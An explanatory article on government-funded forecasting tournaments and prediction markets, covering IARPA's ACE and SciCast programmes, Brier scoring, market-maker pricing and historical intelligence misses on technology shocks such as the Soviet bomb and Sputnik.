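# What government-funded forecasting tournaments reveal about anticipating technology shocks

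## What is a forecasting tournament, and what counts as a technology shock?

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which many people assign probabilities to the possible answers to questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. Since the early 2000s governments have paid for such contests, along with prediction markets, surveys of experts and small offices that watch for new developments. They do so partly because intelligence agencies want to learn about a new weapon or a new kind of computer before a rival state has it working.

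The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, is a leading American sponsor of forecasting tournaments. One of its programmes, Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST), aimed to predict important technical milestones by combining the judgements of many experts. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016), a study for IARPA, found no single accepted definition of technology forecasting. It defined the term as predicting a technology's future characteristics or applications, usually within a particular period.

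### One question from beginning to end

The RAND Forecasting Initiative was a public forecasting platform that has since closed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started it as Foretell, the University of Maryland took it over as INFER, and RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran it last. A typical technology question from the platform's archive is *Will the United States have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2022?* (2021), which opened in July 2021, when the platform was still called Foretell.

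Japan's Fugaku, which ran at 442,010 trillion calculations per second, had held first place since June 2020. The United States expected two machines more than twice as fast. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was due for delivery in 2021 and full use in 2022, while Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, was behind schedule because of delays in obtaining chips. China was developing three machines of the same class. So a forecaster had to judge whether Frontier would run in time and whether a Chinese machine would beat it.

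The resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding a question's answer. Here the answer depended on the June 2022 edition of the Top500 list, a ranking published twice a year, and on each machine's best speed on LINPACK, a standard test in which the computer solves a large system of linear equations. The list covers only the systems its compilers know about, so a Chinese machine that its owners kept off the list could not have changed the answer, however fast it was. Strict criteria make scoring possible, but the question they settle can differ from the one a policymaker wanted answered, which in this case was presumably who was ahead.

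Over the following months, 197 people made 808 forecasts, about four each. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a participant enters a probability from 0 to 100% with a short written rationale and can revise the forecast at any time, but only the last forecast of the day counts.

The platform then combines these into a crowd forecast, a single probability for the whole group. The simplest method is the mean. Suppose five people say 10%, 50%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The mean is 51%, which the one sceptic has pulled down a good deal. The median, the middle value, is 60%. If the sceptic has a poor record and gets half the weight of the others, the weighted mean is about 56%. RAND's platform began with the mean and planned to move to weights based on track record. Metaculus, another public forecasting site, takes a median that gives recent forecasts more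 weight.

The final crowd forecast on the supercomputer question was 58%. Frontier took first place on the June list, and the platform's staff resolved the question as Yes on 31 May 2022.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for total confidence in the wrong answer.

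Suppose one person forecasts a 10% chance of an event and another forecasts 60%. If the event happens, the first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16; lower scores are better. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. The 58% crowd forecast on the supercomputer scored about 0.18, a little better than always saying 50%.

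Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not play. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that under existing schemes a forecaster might announce something other than what he thought would occur, because it paid better. The squared error removes the temptation. If a person believes that the chance is p and announces f, the score to expect is

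p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on f, so the best announcement is the honest one, f = p. But if forecasts are scored by the plain, unsquared error, anyone who thinks an event more likely than not does best by announcing 100%, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*.

Brier added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. Older figures on yes-or-no questions are therefore double the ones here. The same method also suits questions with several answers.

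Kučinskas and colleagues reported in early 2026 that superforecasters, people selected for their top scores in earlier tournaments, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.086 on ForecastBench, a standing set of forecasting questions. Someone who forecast 71% for every event that later happened and 29% for every event that did not would score about the same.

A score needs a baseline for comparison, and one useful baseline is the assumption that nothing changes. In July 2021 that meant forecasting that Fugaku would stay on top, which gave the United States a 0% chance and earned a score of 1 when Frontier won. Question-writers often state the starting position. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024), which opened in December 2024, listed OpenAI first on the Chatbot Arena ranking, so a forecaster could have bet on OpenAI still being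 there eleven months later. Where change is rare, the no-change forecast is hard to beat on average score, which makes it difficult to measure early warning.

The other common benchmark is the long-run frequency, or base rate. In Brier's example it rained on three of ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring about 0.1, so the forecaster knew something about which days would be wet.

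Calibration is a separate quality that measures how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Brier also checked calibration, using a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, so those forecasts were much too confident. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be of little use. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier's point was that forecasts are most useful when they are close to 0 or 100% and still well calibrated.

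Statisticians can split the Brier score into calibration and discrimination, which is how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that do not. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the usual methods suit repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain. Tournament questions cover topics as different as chips, wars and elections, and people revise their forecasts over time, so the usual methods are hard to apply.

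### Tournaments, markets, Delphi surveys and horizon scanning

Besides tournaments, governments use three other methods that also tend to be called "forecasting." The methods differ in what participants do and in whether anyone can score the results afterwards.

| Method | What participants do | Who takes part | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | Put a probability on a question with a checkable answer | Volunteers, analysts, people with good records | A crowd forecast and a score for each person |
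| Prediction market | Buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens | Anyone willing to trade | A price that one can read as a probability |
| Delphi survey | Answer the same questions in rounds, seeing the group's answers in between | A panel of experts | A group estimate, often a date, with the spread of opinion |
| Horizon scanning | Search systematically for early signs of change | Analysts and the specialists they consult | A list of developments, usually without probabilities |

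In a prediction market, a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens implies a 58% probability when it trades at 58 cents. Traders have a reason to be careful because they lose money when they are wrong. But they also choose what to trade. According to Asterisk (2026), an analysis by a former technology chief of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, sports made up roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, one of the two big public exchanges. Kalshi's weekly markets on Covid cases in 2021 attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of these markets implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a set level in the last days of December, which they did.

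Delphi surveys date back to work at RAND in the 1950s. Experts typically name the year in which they expect a particular device or capability. After seeing the group's answers, they may move their estimates towards the middle or keep them and explain why. The dates are often decades away, so checking the forecasts properly takes decades too.

Horizon scanning is the least structured of the four. Staff read journals, patents and news, talk to scientists, and write down what might matter. IARPA's FUSE programme tried to automate part of this work by looking for signs of new fields in scientific and patent literature. The resulting list can't be given a Brier score because it contains no probabilities, but it can include developments that nobody had thought to write a question about, which a tournament cannot.

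Forecasting methods also differ in how far ahead they can forecast. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed staff at a range of federal agencies and sorted their needs into time ranges of 0–5, 5–20 and 20–30 years. They matched prediction markets to the shortest range and trend extrapolation to the longer ones.

### What makes a change a shock

A technology shock is a technical change that arrives much sooner, or goes much further, than the prior trend or the prevailing forecasts implied. The definition needs both comparisons because a change can follow the prior trend and still differ greatly from the forecasts.

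In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, with later updates), the research group AI Impacts measures a departure from the trend by extending the past rate of progress and counting how many years early the new result came. If the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new device that reaches 800 represents a hundred years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls anything over ten years a substantial discontinuity and anything over a hundred a large one.

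By this measure, nuclear weapons were a shock equal to about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. Very few events come near that. AI Impacts looked at 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Such events would presumably be rarer in trends picked at random.

Frontier more than doubled Fugaku's speed, but it was not a shock, because its builders had published the schedule and the open question was whether they would keep to it. A scheduled launch can matter a lot to a government and still leave it plenty of time to prepare.

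Fast progress along a known trend can look like a shock. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs went from amateur strength to far beyond any human player. AI Impacts found that the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. Anyone who had plotted the ratings could have expected programs to overtake human players, even though a champion's loss surprised people who had not followed the trend.

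This measure is partly subjective, because the size of a shock depends on which quantity is plotted and which trend curve is used. Nuclear weapons, for example, were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of ten years or more against straight or exponential trends, but none against a hyperbolic trend, which steepens as it goes. This is a reason to look also at forecasts recorded at the time, since they cannot be changed afterwards to fit.

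### Three ways a government can be caught out

Forecasting tournaments sometimes miss a technology shock because nobody asked about it. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries current without resistance) had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year when physicists found a new family of copper oxides. By AI Impacts' count, the discoveries of 1986 and 1987 included jumps equal to 26 and 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. A question-writer in 1985 would have had little reason to ask about copper oxides. Tournament questions mostly start from what policymakers already worry about, and traders gather on topics already in the news. Asterisk's analysis found evidence that markets help people monitor known risks, but none that they detect new ones. Scores cover only the questions that were asked, so a platform with an excellent average may have had no forecast for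 the event that mattered most.

In other cases, forecasters were asked about an event and gave it a low probability. As Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA's estimators first expected a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they thought it "almost certain" that there would be none before 1951. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. If "almost certain" means 95%, the 1947 forecast gave a 5% chance of a bomb before 1951 and earns a Brier score of 0.90.

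The analysts had evidence for a better forecast in their files. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported shipments of 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for making uranium metal, and the quantity suggested production of as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts instead trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets had too little ore. The question also went partly unasked, since none of the roughly 80 estimates that the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was about the Soviet bomb alone.

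Sometimes the forecast was good but leaders chose not to act on it. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the warnings before the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957. In December 1955, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 it moved that date up to 1957. Advisers had told President Eisenhower that the first country to launch a satellite would gain prestige, but he did not want a race. He chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which carried better instruments but would not be ready before 1958, over an Army proposal that could have flown a year earlier. The public, which had heard none of this, panicked after the launch, and the press blamed the CIA.

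Ryan and Keeley wrote in the CIA's own journal, which has an interest in protecting the agency's reputation, but the dated estimates support their account. In a 1958 review, the agency claimed less: its analysts had said the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957, but had never predicted that they would.

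## What did the US intelligence tournaments and markets prove about accuracy?

In 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research arm, began funding research on prediction markets. Its best-known project, the Policy Analysis Market, would have let the public bet on instability in the Middle East. The Pentagon cancelled it in July 2003, weeks before the first trial, so its accuracy was never tested. The evidence on accuracy comes from the tournament and the classified market that the intelligence agencies started several years later.

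### The Policy Analysis Market

Robin Hanson, in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, describes the plan he helped design at George Mason University. Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement for each of eight countries in each quarter of the year, using about a hundred basic markets. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how a US withdrawal from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. The difficulty was finding enough traders. In an early simulation, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days. The team then tested an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price, which gave the most accurate results in the laboratory.

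On 28 July 2003 Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the project. In his press release, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government*, Wyden listed contracts planned for the market's website, including ones on the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the King of Jordan, and pointed out that buyers would profit if these events happened. The next day newspapers called the market "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque" (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*), and the Pentagon cancelled it before the day was over.

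Hanson told reporters that "unfortunate examples" on the website had ended the programme, according to Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003). He maintains that the senators were wrong about the plan, that the examples were decoration on a sample screen, and that nobody in Congress asked whether DARPA could drop them. He has a stake in that account, and DARPA had told Congress in May that its market research might help to predict a biological attack on Israel. But the project was already in trouble because the Senate had voted to cut off the DARPA office that housed it, over privacy concerns about a separate surveillance project.

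### How a market maker turns trades into a probability

In an ordinary market every buyer needs a seller. On an obscure question there may be none, and then the price stays put even when somebody learns something. Hanson's answer was the logarithmic market scoring rule, under which a program stands ready to trade at any time and moves its price after each trade. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give the price of a contract that pays $100 if an event happens:

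price of Yes = $100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of Yes and No shares that traders have bought, and b is a constant that the organisers choose. A new market has y = n = 0, so the price is $50 and the implied probability is 50%. With b = 250, someone who buys 100 Yes shares moves the price to $59.87, an implied probability of about 60%. The price rises as they buy, so they pay about $55 a share on average.

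The rule is named for its profits, which are differences between logarithmic scores. A trader who moves the probability from p to q ends up with 100b × ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and 100b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not. In the example, that is a gain of about $4,500 or a loss of about $5,500. Like Brier scores, logarithmic scores reward honest forecasts. The organisers fund these rewards and, with b = 250, can lose up to about $17,300 on a question that starts at 50%, though the intelligence tournaments used play money.

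Traders in those tournaments started with $10,000, so one well-informed trader could not always push the price as far as the evidence justified. The purchase above would have used more than half of that budget.

### The ACE tournament

IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE) ran from 2010 to 2015. Its tournament had four seasons of about nine months each, starting in September 2011. Five research groups recruited their own forecasters and chose their own methods, and IARPA scored them all on the same questions. (A later IARPA contest combined human forecasters with machines.)

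The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project began its first year with 2,246 participants. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and the average age was 36. They had no access to classified information. The four seasons produced 482 resolved questions. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) assessed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on the 199 questions of the first two years.

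*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that Good Judgment's best algorithm beat the simple average of the project's control group by 60% and the other research groups by 40%. The 60% is less impressive because the control group's members were randomly assigned to work alone and without training, which made their average a weak benchmark. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of the company that grew out of the project, put the margin over the four rival groups at between 35% and 72%. Both sources are connected to the winning team, but IARPA set the metric.

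### What made the forecasts better

Good Judgment randomly assigned people to different conditions, so it could measure the effects of some of its methods separately. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets instead of alone each improved accuracy by about 10%. Statistical methods for combining forecasts improved accuracy by 35% over a plain average. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't add up to Good Judgment's winning margin.

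The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Forecasters in teams could share news and criticise each other's reasoning. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. The scores are on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, so always saying 50% gives a score of 0.5.

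| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved the scores of people who worked alone by a few hundredths, and working in teams helped more. The project put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, called superforecasters, into five teams of 12, and they had by far the best scores.

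The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because the project picked them rather than assigning people at random. It also gave them a flattering title and surrounded them with able colleagues. They worked much harder too, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since Mellers et al. (2015) found in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that the top scorers did not slip back towards the average in either of the next two years. It is less clear how much of the lead came from talent and how much from the title and the people around them, and Tetlock and colleagues wanted further experiments to find out.

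The statistical method had three steps. It dropped old forecasts, which may have missed recent news. It gave more weight to people with good records, so that in ordinary teams the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. Then it sharpened the average, moving it away from 50% with the formula

sharpened probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the weighted average and a is a number above 1 that the researchers fitted to earlier seasons. For ordinary teams a was 1.5, which turns 70% into 78%. The reason for sharpening is that people hold different pieces of evidence. If five people each say 70% for five different reasons, the combined evidence supports something higher than 70%.

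Sharpening also pushes low forecasts lower, so a crowd average of 10% becomes slightly under 4%. This improves the score on most questions, because most events a crowd thinks unlikely do not happen, but it weakens the signal from a minority who have noticed something the others missed. For early warning, it would be sensible to keep the unsharpened average as well.

### Markets against polls

The Good Judgment Project also ran prediction markets on the same questions as its polls, in which people state probabilities directly and receive a score. The cleanest comparison comes from the fourth season, on 136 questions. Atanasov and colleagues report these Brier scores, again on the scale from 0 to 2:

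| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market with an automated market maker | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll, weighted and sharpened | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Polls came out slightly ahead in both columns, but a gap of about 0.015 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The gap between superforecasters and ordinary crowds was about three times as large, although the ordinary crowds had more than three times as many people. A plain average of the superforecasters' polls was 15% more accurate than the full statistical method applied to the ordinary crowd. Most of the established superforecasters chose for themselves between the market and the polls, which weakens the comparison between the two.

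Within the polls, the elaborate method was only slightly more accurate than the plain average that season, which seems inconsistent with the 35% gain that Tetlock and colleagues reported earlier. Perhaps teammates had already shared most of their evidence, leaving less for sharpening to correct, but no experiment isolated this effect.

The design of a market matters when few people trade. In the third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to a market with the automated market maker or to one where traders dealt directly with each other. Across 147 questions, the automated version was more accurate, and its advantage was largest on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened. Many warning questions would also be obscure and newly written.

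### Analysts with secrets against outsiders

From 2010 to 2020 the US intelligence agencies also ran the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on their classified network. It drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Participants traded points instead of money and could use secret information, which made it possible to study how much that information helped.

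In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top outside forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. The claim spread widely. The published evidence is a study led by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, of 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. In that study, Good Judgment's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market.

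That study did not test superforecasters against analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explain that the winning method pooled ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, and that there was no superforecaster market that year to compare with the analysts' market. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so he cannot have relied on the study's final results. Atanasov and colleagues still repeated the claim that superforecasters beat analysts in 2024.

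The size of the gap also depends on which forecasts one compares. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022), by two writers at the consultancy Arb Research, reviews the study's other results. The outsiders' own market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the outsiders' plain average did noticeably worse, so part of the 34.7% gap came from the weighting and sharpening. The study's researchers had also picked the best method after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it. Nobody knows whether the analysts were experts on the questions they traded.

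The remaining evidence is still useful to a government. On 139 questions, volunteers using public information were as accurate as a market of people with security clearances when both groups traded, and more accurate when a good algorithm combined the volunteers' stated probabilities. Classified information may still be valuable, because a thinly traded market may not reflect everything its members know.

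The accuracy of the agencies' ordinary written reports is also disputed. These reports rarely give numerical probabilities, so Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and asked five experienced analysts what probability each report implied. They put the same questions to the classified market. The market's average error (the absolute difference between forecast and outcome) was 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports. But the analysts often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions rated by more than one analyst, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more.

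In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) used the same data to argue that the comparison was between the market and five people's readings of the reports. Each reader wrote down a personal forecast before opening the report, and these forecasts correlated with what the reader then took the report to imply (r = 0.52). Some correlation is natural, since both numbers concern the same event. The stronger evidence is that the readers' own forecasts, made alone, had an average Brier score of 0.194, practically the same as the market's 0.188 on the 0-to-1 scale. On this evidence, the market beat the reports as these readers understood them, but it's unclear whether the crowd contributed to that result.

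### Short questions on which little changed

The ACE questions covered matters such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, the price of Brent crude oil, and clashes between China and Japan. To learn how accurate crowds could be, IARPA needed many questions with quick and clear answers. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, argues that this made the questions less relevant to policy. Half the questions stayed open for 82 days or less, and the longest in the first two years lasted 418 days.

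Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts looked further ahead, even over these short periods. In the second year, superforecasters scored 0.07 in the last week of a question and 0.25 in the first (lower is better), while untrained people working alone scored 0.26 in the last week and 0.46 in the first. Part of this difference is trivial, since an event that has not happened a week before the deadline probably won't. The first-week scores resemble early warning more closely, and for untrained individuals they were only a little better than always saying 50%. Nobody can extend these results to the five or ten years over which governments worry about technology, because ACE had no questions that long.

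Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that the status quo usually held, with only about 18 of their 99 events happening. Someone who answered 0% every time would have had an average error of about 0.18, compared with 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports. Average error favors extreme answers, but the same strategy's Brier score is also about 0.18, roughly level with Mandel's figure for the market. The market did distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, which a forecaster who always answers 0% cannot do. All six events with market forecasts of 80% or more happened, but only one of the 33 at 20% or below did. Yet the two approaches have nearly the same Brier score.

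One question from the first year shows how an abrupt event can hurt good forecasters' scores. It opened on 1 September 2011 and asked whether a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the historical rate for a period of that length, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned those scores.

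Lowering the probability as a deadline approaches is correct practice, and one such miss is compatible with good calibration, so the teams didn't necessarily reason badly. But the question shows that habits which improve average accuracy, such as starting from the historical rate and drifting towards no change, lead to the largest errors when something sudden happens.

Such a miss would barely change the averages. Someone who gives 5% to an event that then happens scores 1.8 on the scale from 0 to 2. Over the 136 questions of the fourth season, that adds 0.013 to the average, while the superforecaster crowds led the ordinary ones by about 0.045. They could have missed three shocks that the ordinary crowds forecast perfectly and still have finished ahead.

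ACE therefore gives strong evidence that some people forecast political and economic events a few months ahead better than others, and that training, teamwork and careful averaging help. It gives almost no evidence about forecasting technology shocks, which are rare, often take years to arrive, and may have no historical base rate. IARPA funded a separate market, SciCast, to test forecasts of science and technology.

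## How well did SciCast forecast science and technology?

SciCast was a public prediction market for science and technology that George Mason University ran from January 2014 until IARPA's funding ended in June 2015. It was the main product of the ForeST programme and the only large government tournament devoted to technology.

IARPA's *ForeST* programme page lists two other main contractors, BAE Systems and SRI International. IARPA wanted them to improve combinatorial markets, in which a bet on one question can change the probability of another. It also wanted methods for drawing questions from scientific papers and patents, building on the FUSE programme. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers were to help write and resolve the questions.

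The George Mason team had already entered the ACE tournament with DAGGRE, a market on foreign events. In *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2013), Hanson, Twardy and colleagues compared DAGGRE with their plans for SciCast. DAGGRE had about 100 questions open at a time and 300 users a month, some of whom were paid. SciCast was to have about 1,000 open questions and 3,000 users a month, none of them paid.

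### How a trade on one question moves another

In an ordinary prediction market, each question is priced separately. If new aviation rules make drone deliveries more likely, the price of a drone contract changes only when somebody trades on it. SciCast let users link related questions, and its pricing program then kept the prices consistent. In an example from George Mason University's launch statement, if forecasters raised their estimate of the honeybee colonies lost over the winter, the program automatically lowered the forecast for the cherry harvest.

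Here is how it works with invented numbers. One question is whether the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will permit delivery drones by the end of 2016. The other is whether Amazon will deliver a package by drone by the end of 2017. The traders think that the rules have a 40% chance. They give Amazon an 80% chance if the rules come and a 30% chance if they don't. The program turns this into a probability for each combination:

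| | Amazon delivers | Amazon does not deliver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA permits drones | 32% | 8% | 40% |
| FAA does not | 18% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Now a trader who follows the FAA raises the chance of the rules from 40% to 60%. The program multiplies the top row by 1.5 and the row below it by two thirds, so that the rows add up to 60% and 40%. The entries for an Amazon delivery become 48% and 12%, so Amazon's probability rises from 50% to 60% although nobody has traded on Amazon. The trader has said nothing about how much the rules matter to Amazon, so the conditional chances of 80% and 30% stay the same. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, call this step Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence.

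A change to the Amazon forecast also changes the forecast for the rules. If someone starts again from the table and raises the chance of an Amazon delivery from 50% to 70%, the program rescales the columns. The chance of the rules then rises from 40% to about 50%, because a delivery is more likely if the FAA has allowed it.

A user can also bet on the link itself. Suppose an engineer has no opinion about the FAA but thinks Amazon would almost certainly deliver if the rules came. The engineer raises that conditional chance from 80% to 90%. Amazon's overall probability rises to 54%, and the chance of the rules stays the same. Points follow the logarithmic scoring rule that Hanson designed for earlier markets. If the constant b is 100 points, the engineer gains about 12 points if the FAA permits drones and Amazon delivers, and loses about 69 if the FAA permits them and Amazon does not. If the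 FAA never acts, SciCast cancels the bet. People can trade on the part of a problem they understand, which helps with technology questions because few people know both the engineering and the politics.

When a question resolves, the program discards the combinations that are no longer possible. If the FAA issued the rules, the bottom row would disappear and the forecast for Amazon would immediately change to 80%.

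Forty yes-or-no questions have more than a trillion possible combinations of answers, too many to store, so SciCast kept a network that recorded only direct dependencies. Arctic sea ice volume, for example, depended directly on the ice's thickness and extent. Laskey and Sun's paper describes 18 linked questions from 2014 that would have needed over 200 billion probabilities in a full table but needed only about 1,500 in the network. Users could add their own links, though links that took a lot of computing required larger bets.

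All 18 of those questions concerned ecology or the climate, and half were about which trends the next *Global Biodiversity Outlook* report would describe. They show that the method could run on a live market, but they are no evidence that it helped anyone anticipate a new technology.

### Participation and accuracy

*Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018) reports that SciCast's 10,000 participants made a total of 130,000 forecasts on 1,200 questions over 540 days, or about 13 forecasts per person and 110 per question. Although SciCast had many participants, it collected far fewer forecasts per question than Good Judgment, whose forecasters made more than 750 per question in the first two years of ACE.

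At first, SciCast was not allowed to offer its forecasters money or prizes, which Hanson regretted in *Announcing*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. IARPA's team later tried both. In the slides *SciCast*, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report that small payments for activity produced dramatic spikes in trading, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. From November 2014 to March 2015 they offered prizes for accuracy, worth $2,250 each to the top 15 participants and $225 each to the next 135, about $64,000 in all. The slides also show about 200 forecasts a day across roughly 800 questions. If all of those were open, an average question got a new forecast every four days. Prices are easy to disturb in a market with so few trades, and one odd point on the team's calibration chart came from a single user who briefly pushed a forecast to the top of its range and then put it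 back.

Twardy reports an average error of 0.3 over 619 completed questions, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss, and an error of 0.1 with the prizes. He does not define the error, and two common measures both give a coin toss 0.5 on a yes-or-no question. If he used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an error of 0.3 is equivalent to always putting 70% on the correct answer. If he used Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, it is equivalent to always putting about 61% on the correct answer.

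Under either reading, the score does not show whether SciCast beat the no-change forecast. On yes-or-no questions, always answering 0% would have beaten an absolute error of 0.3 if fewer than 30% of the events happened. If 0.3 is a Brier score, the threshold is 15%. Project milestones often slip, so shares that low are plausible.

The improvement with prizes, from 0.3 to 0.1, is large and may be partly real. But prizes give people good reason to trade on questions that are about to close and to keep their forecasts up to date, and forecasts made shortly before the deadline are much easier. It's hard to tell how much the prizes improved foresight without knowing how long before closing Twardy's team measured each forecast.

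### Forty per cent better than what?

A poster for the programme, IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, reports that independent testing found SciCast "exceeds current accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%". It doesn't name the benchmarks. "Up to" suggests that 40% was the best of several comparisons, and the typical improvement could have been much smaller.

George Mason University explained the same figure in its January 2014 launch statement, which said the SciCast method had done 40% better than a simple average of people's forecasts in a two-year test on geopolitical questions. SciCast had only just opened, so the test must have been of DAGGRE, which ran from September 2011 to May 2013. A simple average is also a modest benchmark, and Good Judgment's best algorithm beat its own control group's average by a wider margin in the same tournament.

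IARPA's 40% figure could also come from a comparison with random guessing, since Twardy's error figure of 0.3 is exactly 40% lower than a coin toss's 0.5. In that case the claim would be true but not very impressive. Alternatively, the independent testers may have run a proper comparison on technology questions, and IARPA may have published only the headline result. The public figures support the claim that SciCast beat a coin toss on the questions that closed, but they don't establish that it beat an average of its own users' opinions or that linking questions improved the forecasts.

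### What the questions were about

IARPA's poster gives four sample questions. *Question Authority*, published with the January 2015 predictions issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, lists twelve more, including the one on Amazon. The table shows the best-known questions and their outcomes.

| Question | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| What will the consumer version of Google Glass cost on release? | Announced product | Google never released one |
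| Will "Microsoft 10" launch with Kinect-based gesture control? | Feature of an announced product | Windows 10 launched without it in July 2015 |
| Will DARPA's Mobile Hotspots programme enter its third phase by the end of June 2015? | Scheduled milestone | Unconfirmed |
| Will Amazon deliver its first package by drone by the end of 2017? | Announced project | It did so in December 2016 |
| When will a spacecraft win the Google Lunar XPrize? | Contest with a deadline | The prize expired in 2018 without a winner |
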